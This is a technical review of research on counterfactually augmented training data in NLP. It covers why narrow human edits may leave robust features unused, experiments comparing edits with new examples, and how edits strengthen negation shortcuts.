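Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) call the neglect of unedited features "myopia" in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*. The term first appeared in a shorter version of the work, *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023). They analyse myopia with Fisher's linear discriminant, which divides the difference between two classes' averages by the scatter within each class. When fitted to the original data, the discriminant gives weights $\Phi_e$, $\Phi_u$ and $\Phi_r$ to the edited, unedited and spurious features,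 but only $\Phi_e$ remains when it is fitted to counterfactually augmented data.

To compare the two classifiers, Fan and colleagues calculate the cosine of the angle between each one's weights and the robust model's weights, where a value of 1 means the same direction:

$$\cos\theta_{\text{original}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{|\Phi_r|^2}{|\Phi_e|^2 + |\Phi_u|^2}}}, \qquad \cos\theta_{\text{augmented}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{|\Phi_u|^2}{|\Phi_e|^2}}}.$$

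With the numbers from Proposition 1, these come to 0.71 and $\sqrt{a}$, which are equal at $a = 0.5$. So a different criterion gives the corrected threshold rather than the published one. This agreement isn't independent evidence that myopia occurs in language models, because Fan and colleagues adopt Joshi and He's assumptions about the features.

They use the result to explain why counterfactuals have helped more in sentiment analysis than in natural language inference. A review's sentiment depends on relatively few robust features, so editors tend to reach most of them, whereas inference can depend on the verb, the number, the place and many other features. This explanation fits the early results, but it was offered after the fact, and nobody has counted the features in either task. Fan and colleagues also show five film-review sentences that a model trained on counterfactuals got wrong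 and a model trained on originals got right. One begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops" and goes on to praise the film's style. They suggest that the model pays too little attention to "but" because minimal edits swap words and seldom change sentence structure. The five sentences were selected, so they illustrate this idea but are weak evidence for it.

Their analysis also suggests a remedy, which is to take a weighted average of the classifier trained on originals and the one trained on counterfactuals. The first uses all the robust features but also the spurious ones, and the second uses neither the spurious features nor the unedited robust ones. The average can be closer to the robust model than either classifier is. At $a = 0.5$, the best average has a cosine of 0.82 with the robust model, compared with 0.71 for each classifier alone.

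A simpler way to get a similar effect is to add fewer counterfactuals. Joshi and He's calculation assumes one counterfactual for every original, which is what makes the unedited features cancel exactly. Solving the least-squares equation for other mixtures gives these errors, on test data where the spurious features are uninformative:

| Counterfactuals in the training set | $a = 0.25$ | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 0.8$ |
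|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 10% | 0.143 | 0.113 | 0.087 |
| 25% | 0.169 | 0.106 | 0.049 |
| 50% | 0.300 | 0.167 | 0.056 |

When edited examples make up 10% of the mix, even edits that cover only a quarter of the robust signal reduce the error, but at 50% the same edits nearly double it. The harm in Proposition 1 depends on the share of edited examples as much as on how narrow the edits are. Similarly, when Joshi and He replaced only 10% of a larger inference dataset with edits of a single type, the edits no longer consistently hurt performance on other types. They credit the many remaining seed examples with keeping the model from overfitting to the edits.

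If an experiment finds that narrow counterfactuals fail in a dataset of half edited and half unedited text, more varied edits might fix the problem, but so might more unedited text.

### Whether features cause the label

Before Joshi and He's paper, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) examined the opposite question of why counterfactuals work when they do, in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They also used a linear model with normal distributions, but they considered two directions of causation.

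In the causal version, a hidden variable influences two features, only one of which affects the label. A film's genre, for example, might influence both how good the film is and which words a reviewer uses. If both features are measured perfectly, a regression gives the non-causal one a weight of zero. If the causal feature is measured with noise, and every coefficient and variance is set to 1, its weight falls from 1 to 0.6. The weight of the non-causal feature rises from 0 to 0.2, because it now carries information that the noisy measurement has lost. Text has no literal measurement noise, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that the imperfect features a network learns from a limited sample have the same effect. Editing the causal feature removes the hidden variable's influence on it, and with it the non-causal feature's connection to the label, so the regression stops using the non-causal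 feature even when the noise remains.

In the other version, called anticausal, the label produces the features, as when a reviewer's opinion determines what they write. The regression then uses both features even without noise. With all values set to 1 again, the weights are 0.63 and 0.13. Joshi and He's model is also anticausal.

Both versions have only one causal feature, so an editor can't miss any. Adding a second one to the causal version gives a result that does not fit well with the argument from narrow edits. Suppose the label is $y = x_e + x_u + \varepsilon$, where the two features are independent and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The editor must turn $y$ into $-y$ by changing only $x_e$, so the size of the change depends on $x_u$. If $x_e$, $x_u$ and $\varepsilon$ all have variance 1, least squares on the originals and counterfactuals together gives both features a weight of 0.75. Without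 noise, both get a weight of 1. A spurious feature that was correlated with $x_e$ gets a weight of zero. In this example, training on incomplete edits stops the task model from using the spurious feature, but the model still uses the robust feature that the editor left alone.

An edit compensates for whatever it leaves in place. If an editor must make a review negative without touching "the acting is superb", the editor has to make the rest harsher, and the extra harshness shows how much the praise counts. In Joshi and He's model, the editor makes the same change regardless of what else the text contains, so the data don't include this information.

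Real edits seem to include both kinds. One wrong detail is enough to make a hypothesis contradict its premise, so an editor can swap "eating" for "drinking" without looking at the number of children. That is close to Joshi and He's model. But to turn a contradiction into an entailment, the editor has to repair every wrong detail, including the number of children if that is wrong. Models should therefore be most likely to neglect unedited features where a single change always suffices, which describes much of natural language inference but perhaps less of sentiment analysis.

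Kaushik and colleagues tested their own account by replacing words in the training data with random ones. If the edited words act like causal features, replacing them should lower accuracy most on data from another source. Replacing the unedited words should lower it much less there, and might even raise it. For the inference experiment, they used words that people had highlighted as relevant to the label, and kept only pairs with at least ten such words. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they replaced all the words in question.

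| Task model and training data | Words replaced | Test data from the same source | Test data from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, IMDb reviews | Edited | about −11 | −28.7 (Yelp) |
| SVM, IMDb reviews | Unedited | about −10 | +1.5 (Yelp) |
| BERT, IMDb reviews | Edited | −18.4 | −31.4 (Yelp) |
| BERT, IMDb reviews | Unedited | −16.1 | −13.6 (Yelp) |
| BERT, SNLI pairs | Highlighted | −19.7 | −22.3 (MNLI) |
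| BERT, SNLI pairs | Not highlighted | −6.2 | −4.8 (MNLI) |

The edited words clearly matter more for generalisation, a pattern that disappeared when the researchers let a network's attention or gradients choose the words instead of people. But the results for unedited words are more relevant to narrow edits. For the SVM, those words were useless or slightly harmful on Yelp, as expected if they are spurious. BERT lost 13.6 points without them. Perhaps they contained robust features that the editors had no need to change, or perhaps BERT, which learned from fluent text, performs badly when the text contains random words. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative and offer the linear model as a useful abstraction, not a full account.

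### Editors who guess the context

Edits can also be too narrow when a text has more than one possible reading and the editor considers only the most likely one. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) studies this problem for edits that change a spurious feature and keep the label. Such edits are the reverse of counterfactual examples as defined here.

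In their example, a model must predict whether a product review is helpful, and the reviewer's opinion of the product is spurious. Nine in ten reviewers are sincere, and write in a positive tone when they like the product and a negative tone when they don't. The rest are sarcastic, and write in a positive tone about products they dislike and a neutral tone about products they like. Suppose an editor must rewrite a positive review as if the reviewer held the opposite opinion. The reviewer is 90% likely to be sincere, so the editor assumes so and writes a negative version. If the reviewer was in fact sarcastic, the rewrite should have been neutral. If every editor guesses the same way, no positive review gets a neutral counterpart. The model learns to treat positive and negative tones alike, but it may still treat a neutral tone differently.

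Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing the context never forces a model to ignore more than considering every context would, and sometimes less. Their proof includes a numerical example. Let $X = Z + 2U$, where $Z$ is spurious and equals $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and $U$ is $-1$, $0$ or $1$ with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. When $X = 1$, either $Z = 1$ and $U = 0$, or $Z = -1$ and $U = 1$. The latter is twice as likely, so the editor assumes it, switches $Z$ to $1$ and produces $X = 3$. Likewise, an editor who sees $-1$ produces $-3$. The model therefore learns to treat $1$ like $3$ and $-1$ like $-3$. Considering every context would also have linked $1$ to $-1$, so the model would have had to treat all four values alike.

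Here the task model keeps using a spurious feature, whereas in Joshi and He's model it discards a robust one. The causes are related, however, and the argument probably carries over to label-flipping edits, since an editor who never suspects sarcasm will never edit it. Hiring more editors would not help if they all make the same guess. Mouli and colleagues propose suggesting contexts to the editors, either sampled according to their probability or chosen to cover all the likely ones. They offer the theorem and the example but no experiment, so how often this happens in practice is an open question.

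### Nonlinear models and correlated features

In Joshi and He's set-up, even a nonlinear model such as a neural network would not recover the unedited features. With equal numbers of originals and counterfactuals, the unedited and spurious features contribute the same factor, $\cosh(\mu_u^\top x_u + \mu_s^\top x_s)$, to the probability of an example under either label. This factor cancels when the two labels are compared, so the best possible classifier uses $x_e$ alone.

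A flexible model can still use the features that the edits leave alone if it can tell edited texts from unedited ones. It can then learn separate rules for the two and use those features only on unedited texts. Kaushik's earlier experiments suggested that edited reviews do have quirks of their own. Such quirks, which one would normally want to remove, could protect a model from myopia on natural text.

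The assumption that features are independent given the label is more fragile. Joshi and He make this assumption, and Fan and colleagues list it among the limitations of their analysis. Suppose instead that the edited and unedited features have a correlation of 0.5 within each class, that each has a squared average of 0.5, and that the edit still changes only one of them. The edited feature then gets a weight of 0.54 and the unedited one gets $-0.22$. After augmentation, the unedited feature has no correlation with the label, but it shares some random variation with the edited one, so least squares subtracts it to reduce that noise. A sign of the positive label now lowers the model's score for that label, which is worse than ignoring the sign. Correlated features can therefore make the problem worse, though edits that compensate for the rest of the text, as in the causal version, can remove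 it.

### Limited data and pretraining

With unlimited data, the error of the model without counterfactuals stays at 1/6, however many new seeds are added. The calculation therefore leaves out the disadvantage of spending a fixed budget on edits instead of new seeds.

Limited data also change which features a model uses. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study a regression in which the label depends only on a core feature, such as the boat in a picture, and not on the background. To measure reliance on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object and check whether the prediction still varies with the original label. Given enough examples to determine the weights, plain least squares does not rely on the background on average, but ridge regression, which penalises large weights and often predicts better from limited data,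 does. They prove that the penalty with the lowest error on data from the same source lies in a range where increasing the penalty increases reliance on the background. Tuning a model on held-out examples would therefore tend to select one that uses spurious features. This supports Kaushik and colleagues' suggestion that learning from limited samples has an effect like measurement noise. Bombari and Mondelli also show that a simple kind of nonlinear network behaves like a linear regression with a larger penalty, which is some reason to think their analysis applies beyond linear models.

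The last assumption is that the model starts from nothing. A pretrained language model already knows that "two" and "three" differ, and it is natural to expect this knowledge to survive fine-tuning on a few thousand edits. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, give a reason for doubt. They consider logistic regression on training data that vary in only some directions, and prove that gradient descent ends at

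$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}.$$

The term $w^*_{\text{ref}}$ depends only on the training data. Pretraining supplies the starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$, and training preserves them only in directions where the training data don't vary at all.

For counterfactual data, the theorem implies that pretraining would preserve what the model learned about features missing from the dataset, but not about features that are present and unedited. The argument from narrow edits does not make this distinction. If the seed examples never mention numbers, the model keeps whatever it learned about numbers in pretraining. If the seeds mention numbers but the editors never change them, the data determine the weight on numbers, and in a half-and-half mix that weight is close to zero. However, the theorem describes training that runs to completion, and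 researchers usually fine-tune language models for only a few passes over the data, so more of the starting weights may survive.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments, all on images, are consistent with the theorem. Pretrained models coped better than models trained from scratch when the test images were upside down or had an unfamiliar tint, but had almost no advantage when a tint that predicted the label in training no longer did so in the test. Another result in the same paper suggests that diversity isn't always needed. A pretrained model fine-tuned on 64 images, chosen so that hair colour was free of the usual biases, was more robust than one fine-tuned on the whole of CelebA, a large set of photographs of celebrities. The 64 images were not diverse, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that they didn't need to be, because pretraining supplied what they lacked. If text works the same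 way, a small and narrow set of counterfactuals could be enough for a well-pretrained model, provided that it doesn't make the model ignore features it learned in pretraining. However, when Joshi and He tested two language models on inference data from another source, counterfactuals made little difference to BERT and lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, which had more pretraining.

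## Experiments with human-written edits

The measured benefit of counterfactuals depends on what researchers compare them with. Adding edits to a fixed set of seeds usually raises accuracy. Fan and colleagues report that BERT scored 54.3% on MNLI after training on SNLI seeds alone, and 63.5% after training on the seeds plus the edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected. *CREST* (2023) reports that adding human-written edits also raised sentiment accuracy on every out-of-distribution test set. But BERT's augmented training set was nearly five times as large as the seed set, and the same number of ordinary examples would presumably have helped too. A harder test is to compare the edits with an equal number of new, unedited examples.

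### Edits in place of new examples

Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa for natural language inference on 8,300 pairs made up of seeds and counterfactuals, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 seeds alone. They drew five samples of ordinary pairs, trained 20 times in each round with varying settings, and compared median accuracies on the 20,000 validation pairs of MNLI. The model trained on seeds and counterfactuals did better than the one trained on seeds alone, but no better than the one trained on ordinary pairs.

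Huang and colleagues suggest that the improvement over the seeds may come from more varied wording, since the edits roughly double the number of different four-word sequences. But they also found that the ordinary pairs produced about the same accuracy on MNLI as the edited set, even though the ordinary pairs contain far more of these sequences (60,200 against 42,500). Either this much extra variety makes little difference, or the edits made up for having less of it by showing which words decide the label.

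Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with three models in *PairCFR*, a paper mainly about a new training method. They used ordinary fine-tuning to compare the same human edits with an equal amount of plain SNLI data, and trained all the models, including SBERT, as classifiers. The table gives accuracies, with plain training data first and counterfactually augmented data second.

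| Test data | BERT | RoBERTa | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 78.9 → 73.5 | 85.2 → 80.9 | 77.0 → 71.6 |
| MNLI, matched | 57.4 → 58.5 | 70.4 → 70.4 | 53.9 → 55.9 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 59.4 → 60.8 | 71.3 → 70.8 | 55.9 → 58.7 |
| Negation stress test | 41.0 → 35.4 | 52.5 → 45.8 | 45.2 → 35.1 |
| Word-overlap stress test | 50.8 → 54.7 | 61.8 → 64.8 | 48.3 → 54.9 |

MNLI's "matched" and "mismatched" halves differ in whether their genres also occur in MNLI's own training set, so both are out-of-distribution for a model trained on SNLI. On these two rows, the counterfactuals change scores by −0.5 to +2.8 points, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding of no clear advantage. All three models lose four to six points on SNLI itself.

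Some of the edits also have the wrong label. When Chen and colleagues showed a sample to new annotators, the majority chose the intended label for 82.6% of the edits overall, but for only 73.4% of those meant to turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. A tie on MNLI may therefore understate how much correctly labelled edits could help.

Human-written edits first succeeded in sentiment analysis, but Qiu and colleagues found smaller gains there. Training with counterfactuals left BERT's accuracy at 86.4% on Amazon reviews, raised it from 81.7% to 83.3% on Twitter posts, and lowered it from 91.0% to 89.9% on Yelp reviews. Kaushik and colleagues had found larger gains on the same three sources, mostly because their BERT model scored only 80.0% on Amazon without counterfactuals. Better training on ordinary reviews seems to achieve much of what the edits achieved in 2019.

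The advantage is larger in some other classification tasks. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) replaced part of the training data with human edits without changing its total size. They measured macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class, averaged over the classes. On data from another source, BERT's score rose from 0.83 to 0.85 for sentiment, from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech and from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism. An edit can therefore help more than a new example, although in natural language inference the two have so far helped about equally.

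### What an edit costs

If edits are cheaper than new examples, they are worth collecting even when a model trained on them does only as well as one trained on the same number of new examples. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) made this case for yes/no questions in *More Bang for Your Buck*. They started from about 4,000 BoolQ questions and asked crowdworkers to reverse the answer by adding or removing up to four terms. The workers kept trying until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had low confidence in the correct answer. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers discarded those without a consistent majority answer. The final set had 17,323 questions, including the original BoolQ questions.

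They call a seed and its edits a cluster. Suppose a new question costs one unit, an edit costs $r$ units, and each cluster contains $c$ questions. A budget of $b$ units then pays for $C$ clusters, where

$$b = (1 + (c-1)r)\, C.$$

With a budget of 1,500 units and no edits, the researchers get 1,500 questions. If an edit costs a third as much as a new question ($r = 1/3$), a cluster of one new question and three edits costs two units, so the same budget pays for 750 clusters, or 3,000 questions. At $r = 0.6$ it pays for about 2,140 questions, and at $r = 1$ it pays for 1,500, the same number as without edits.

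Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and estimated that a new question might cost $0.60. With a fixed budget at those prices, training RoBERTa on clusters of questions and their edits was about 10% better on expert-written BoolQ edits and 5% better on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset from a different source. The clusters kept an advantage until an edit cost about 0.6 times as much as a new question. When the researchers instead fixed the number of questions at 3,700 and varied the cluster size from one to four, cluster size made no difference on two of their three test sets. The benefit comes mainly from having more questions, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' result.

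A comparison in their appendix is less favourable to edits. One model was trained on all 9,427 BoolQ training questions and another on all 9,727 questions in the edited training set. The model trained on the crowdworkers' edits did better on MultiRC (76.5% against 70.3%) and on other questions from the same workers (78.4% against 68.7%), but slightly worse on the experts' edits (69.3% against 71.1%). It seems to have learned how these workers edit, more than how to handle small changes in general. The MultiRC gain is encouraging, but that test has only 260 questions, and the gain amounts to 16 of them. A model trained on both datasets did best on MultiRC (78.8%) and the experts' edits (76.4%).

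The time it takes to write a new question is also a guess. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) measured how long annotators took to write inference examples under five procedures. In two of them, annotators wrote a hypothesis for each label by editing prefilled text, either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence. Editing did not save time, though Bowman and colleagues had expected it to. Under all five procedures, annotators spent three to four minutes on a prompt, which usually yielded three sentence pairs.

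These annotators were not flipping the label of a finished example, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about counterfactuals. Kaushik and colleagues' workers took four or five minutes per edit. By those figures, an edit takes at least three times as long as a new pair, although the two studies used different workers and different texts. Khashabi and colleagues' ratio of one third may hold for short yes/no questions, where changing a word or two is enough, but not for other tasks.

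### Training on one type of edit

Unlike these comparisons, Joshi and He's experiments vary how diverse the edits are, using the six perturbation types from Wu and colleagues' rules. For natural language inference, they took the three types with enough examples (lexical, insert and resemantic) and built a training set for each from 700 seed examples and 700 edits of that type. They trained RoBERTa on each set and tested it on edits of all six types. The baseline is a model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracies averaged over five random seeds, with the test edit types along the top.

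| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insert edits | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

The model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on insertions but only 67.8% on word replacements, more than seven points below the model trained without counterfactuals. Training on one type of edit lowered accuracy on a different type in 11 of 15 cases. Resemantic edits were an exception, presumably because the type is so broad.

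The insertions probably did badly because adding words tends to make a statement more specific, as when "the man" becomes "the tall man". A premise that entails the short version often does not settle whether the longer one is true. A model could therefore learn from 700 such pairs that extra words count against entailment, which would not help it compare "running" with "swimming". The same rule works in reverse for deletions, the one unseen type on which this model beat the baseline.

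However, most of the losses disappeared when Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data, as they report in their appendix. They did this because the main results use only one sample and the accuracies varied a lot between random seeds (the model trained on lexical edits has a standard deviation of 5.3 points on insertions). The next table shows the difference from ordinary SNLI in the repeated experiment, in percentage points.

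| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical edits | +6.8 | +2.7 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| Insert edits | −4.0 | +7.6 | −2.1 | −1.0 | −9.0 | +5.2 |
| Resemantic edits | +2.2 | +5.2 | +1.6 | +1.7 | +0.5 | +6.8 |

Now only four of the 15 unseen cases show a loss, and all four involve insertions. Joshi and He say that most of the trends hold, and it is still true that lexical and insert edits help most on their own type. But the stronger claim, that training on one type makes a model worse on the others than no counterfactuals would, holds up for insertions only. (The largest loss, on negation, also comes from a test set of 80 examples.)

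Joshi and He found similar results for question answering, using Khashabi and colleagues' edits. Training on edited questions alone gave results no better than guessing, so they kept the BoolQ training set of 9,427 questions and replaced 683 of them with edits of a single type. Accuracy rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons with an unseen edit type. Training with lexical edits, for example, raised accuracy on changed quantifiers from 61.0% to 70.8%. It even gave higher accuracy on resemantic edits (80.8%) than training with resemantic edits did (75.6%), another sign that the two categories overlap. Accuracy fell only after training with negation edits, by 2.6 points on lexical edits and 2.2 on resemantic ones.

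Edits make up 7% of the training data in this experiment and half of it in the inference experiment. The linear model of the previous section predicts that narrow edits do less harm when they make up a smaller share of the data, and Joshi and He's test with 7,000 inference examples, 10% of them edits, is consistent with this. In that test, training on insertions no longer reduced accuracy on word replacements (80.4%, against 79.9% without edits), and the largest loss on any unseen type was 1.5 points. The benefit also shrank, with accuracy on insertions improving by less than a point.

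### Adding types while the total stays fixed

Joshi and He's most direct test of the argument from narrow edits measures accuracy on MNLI, because the argument is about data from a different source and the earlier tests in this series all use edited examples. They started with a training set whose edits were all insertions and added one type of edit at a time until all six were present. They kept the total at 1,400 examples, half of them seeds, so each new type replaced some edits of the earlier types. Accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types, and the model trained on all six beat one trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs.

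The amount of data and the share of edits stay fixed, so neither can explain the result, but the order in which the types were added might. Joshi and He used only one order, starting with insertions, the type that transferred worst. In the repetition with five samples, the model trained on insertions scored 66.0% over all types of edit, while those trained on lexical and resemantic edits scored 70.4% and 70.8%. Replacing some of the insertions with almost any other type would probably have raised accuracy on MNLI, even if variety itself did not help.

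A comparison with 700 resemantic edits alone would help show whether the mixture's gain on MNLI comes from better edits or from more types. If the resemantic edits did as well as the mixture, better edits would explain the gain. Six types allow 63 combinations, few enough to try them all with models of this size, and averaging the results for combinations with the same number of types would show the effect of that number. The number of types is only a rough measure of diversity, though, because "resemantic" covers many kinds of change and "negation" covers one.

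Sen and colleagues' experiments on sexism and hate speech are a second test of variety at a fixed size. They separated edits that directly change what the model should detect, such as swapping a gender word in a sexist post, from edits that use general devices such as negation. They then trained BERT with either kind alone or with equal parts of both, with edits making up 10% to 20% of the data. The mixture did best for hate speech, while direct edits alone did best for sexism, especially at the higher proportion.

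This split result makes sense if the aim is to cover the features that decide labels in the test data. When one feature decides most of them, further types of edit take up space in the training data without covering much that is new. The classification is approximate, though, because Sen and colleagues assigned each edit a type by searching for words from lists, which gave the right type for 89 of the 100 pairs they checked.

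*Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) left one type of edit out instead of adding types, using eight types of machine-written edits for sentiment classification. RoBERTa's error rate on a given type was about 2% when the training data included that type, between 5% and 13% when they included only the other seven, and between 17% and 21% without any counterfactuals. Training on seven types therefore helped considerably with the eighth, but less than including the eighth did. The remaining gap was widest for quantifiers and resemantic edits and narrowest for insertions.

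Qiu and colleagues used their own method to train the language model T5 on one of the four human edits per SNLI seed, then on two, three and all four. Accuracy on matched MNLI pairs rose from 65.2% to 71.0%. They credit the diversity of the edits, but the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from that of size. T5 trained on 20,000 unedited pairs scored 69.5%, which suggests that 8,300 examples with counterfactuals are at least as good as 20,000 without them, given a suitable training method.

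### Dataset size and pretraining

If edits keep repeating a few patterns, collecting more of them should help less and less. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on growing amounts of counterfactually augmented SNLI data and compared it with training on equal amounts of ordinary SNLI. Below about 2,000 examples, the counterfactuals gave higher accuracy on MNLI. Above that, their benefit levelled off and the ordinary data gave higher accuracy. Joshi and He conclude that new ordinary examples keep adding robust features, while new edits mostly change the same features again.

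The curves fit that explanation, but a shortage of seeds is a simpler one that also fits. Only about one in five examples in the full augmented dataset is a seed, so even perfectly varied edits might fall behind. Adding edit types while holding the dataset size fixed avoids this problem, because the number of seeds stays at 700, but Joshi and He ran that test only at 1,400 examples, where counterfactuals still have the advantage.

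For BoolQ, training on 1,000 counterfactuals worked about as well as training on 1,000 ordinary questions, but the score on MultiRC fell as Joshi and He added more counterfactuals. They suspect that the model overfitted to the types of edit in the dataset. Khashabi and colleagues had used the same edits and also tested RoBERTa on MultiRC, but their model scored six points higher when trained on the full edited set than when trained on BoolQ. Joshi and He report F1 instead of accuracy because the test set is unbalanced. This may explain part of the disagreement, but neither paper resolves it.

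Joshi and He also compared BERT with RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, by fine-tuning both on the full dataset and testing them on MNLI. When counterfactuals replaced ordinary pairs, BERT's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, while RoBERTa's fell from 73.8% to 70.0%. They suggest that a better-pretrained model can already learn from ordinary data what it would have learned from the edits.

The direction of this finding looks right, but the loss for RoBERTa may be a fluke. Averaged over the two halves of MNLI, Qiu and colleagues' RoBERTa scored 70.6% with counterfactuals, close to Joshi and He's figure. But their baseline, trained on ordinary SNLI, scored 70.8%, three points lower than Joshi and He's. A lucky SNLI sample could produce such a gap. In the experiment with 1,400 examples, training on Joshi and He's main SNLI sample gave 67.8% over all types of edit, while the average over five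 samples was 64.9%. Samples of 8,300 should vary less, so luck may not fully explain the gap.

In some experiments, counterfactuals helped weaker models more than stronger ones. Qiu and colleagues found that they added 2.4 points on MNLI for SBERT, the weakest of the three models, 1.3 for BERT and nothing for RoBERTa. Kaushik and colleagues' weaker classifiers had also gained the most. But stronger models don't always gain less. *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models* (2023) reports that machine-written counterfactual data for question answering improved T5's out-of-domain scores by 4.5% to 8.0% at every size from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

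### Shortcuts that the edits strengthen

Narrow edits can also strengthen shortcuts, such as the link between negation words and contradiction that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI. Joshi and He report that contradiction was the most common label for seed hypotheses containing a negation word, and that its share was even larger for counterfactual hypotheses containing one.

The models trained on counterfactuals learned to associate negation words with contradiction. The negation set from Naik and colleagues' stress tests appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MNLI's validation data, which leaves the correct label unchanged. RoBERTa scored 57.5% on this set after training on ordinary SNLI and 49.6% after training on counterfactuals. On natural MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, it scored 63.3% and 55.7%, respectively.

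Huang and colleagues found the same weakness, and in their experiment the augmented data did worse than even the 1,700 seeds alone. The edits were added to those seeds, so a shortage of seeds can't explain the loss, and the edits themselves must have done harm. Qiu and colleagues' figures show the same weakness in three models, with losses of between 5.5 and 10.2 points, which makes it the most consistent result about human-written edits.

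The harm does not seem inherent in editing. When Bowman and colleagues' annotators edited a copy of the premise, the link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared, and no strong new association replaced it. Those annotators were professionals, and the researchers gave them regular feedback that discouraged systematic patterns. Crowdworkers may overuse "not" because nobody tells them to stop. But having fewer artifacts did not make the data more useful for training. When Bowman and colleagues fine-tuned models on each of their five datasets and then on eight other language tasks, the dataset from the standard procedure gave the best results, despite its artifacts.

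The evidence on word overlap is weaker. Among hypotheses that take more than 90% of their words from the premise, Joshi and He found a larger share of entailments in the counterfactual data than in the seeds, which should encourage the shortcut that HANS exposes. But their models scored below 10% on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails, with or without counterfactuals, and Huang and colleagues' models scored below 3% on HANS-style examples. These scores are too close to zero to show whether the edits made things worse. Counterfactuals helped all three of Qiu and colleagues' models on the word-overlap stress test, but that test checks for a different error. It lowers the overlap by appending "and true is true" to the hypothesis, so a model fails if it treats words missing from the premise as a sign against entailment.

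### How far the results carry to newer models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from fine-tuned models with at most a few hundred million parameters, and Qiu and colleagues describe their models as relatively old. For such models, it is reasonably certain that training on human edits of SNLI gives about the same accuracy on MNLI as training on new pairs, and that the edits strengthen the negation shortcut. The evidence that a wider range of edits improves out-of-distribution accuracy is weaker. It comes from one experiment that added edit types in a single order, starting with the worst, and from an improvement on hate speech but not on sexism.

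No one seems to have published a repeat of Joshi and He's experiments with a model from 2025 or 2026, but recent results show that the underlying problem outlasted BERT. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, scored about 93% on MNLI and 99.5% on the HANS pairs where "entailment" is correct, but 43.4% on the pairs where it isn't. The 43.4% is far better than BERT's score in 2019, but still leaves plenty of errors for a good set of edits to fix.

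Researchers also use the human edits as test data. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), which studies counterfactuals in several languages, uses Kaushik and colleagues' SNLI edits as an out-of-distribution test for models trained on machine-written counterfactuals. Such a test can show whether a model handles small changes to a sentence, but it is a poor guide to performance on ordinary text from a new source, because Khashabi and colleagues' model gained almost ten points on one group's edits and lost points on another's.

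## What a generator fine-tuned on a fixed dataset can produce

According to the argument from narrow edits, a generator fine-tuned on a fixed dataset can produce only the range of edits in that dataset, so replacing human editors with one keeps the edits narrow. Whether this is right depends on how fine-tuning works and what input the generator receives.

### How fine-tuning shapes the edits

For each pair in the tuning data, the generator assigns a probability $q(\tilde{x} \mid x)$ to the edited text $\tilde{x}$ given the seed $x$. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to minimise the average of $-\log q(\tilde{x} \mid x)$. With enough pairs, this average is lowest when $q$ equals $p$, the distribution the pairs came from. If editors insert "not" into 60% of sentences of a certain kind, the best-fitting generator will insert it 60% of the time. An edit that never occurs in the pairs gets a low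 probability, though rarely zero, because the model retains some of what it learned in pretraining.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, work out what this means for diversity. They use the collision probability, the chance that two independent outputs for the same prompt are identical:

$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2.$$

If four edits are equally likely, $C = 1/4$, and $1/C$ gives the effective number of choices, which is four. They prove that

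$$|C(q) - C(p)| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)},$$

where $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the amount by which the generator's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. A generator that fits its tuning distribution closely can therefore be neither much less diverse than that distribution nor much more.

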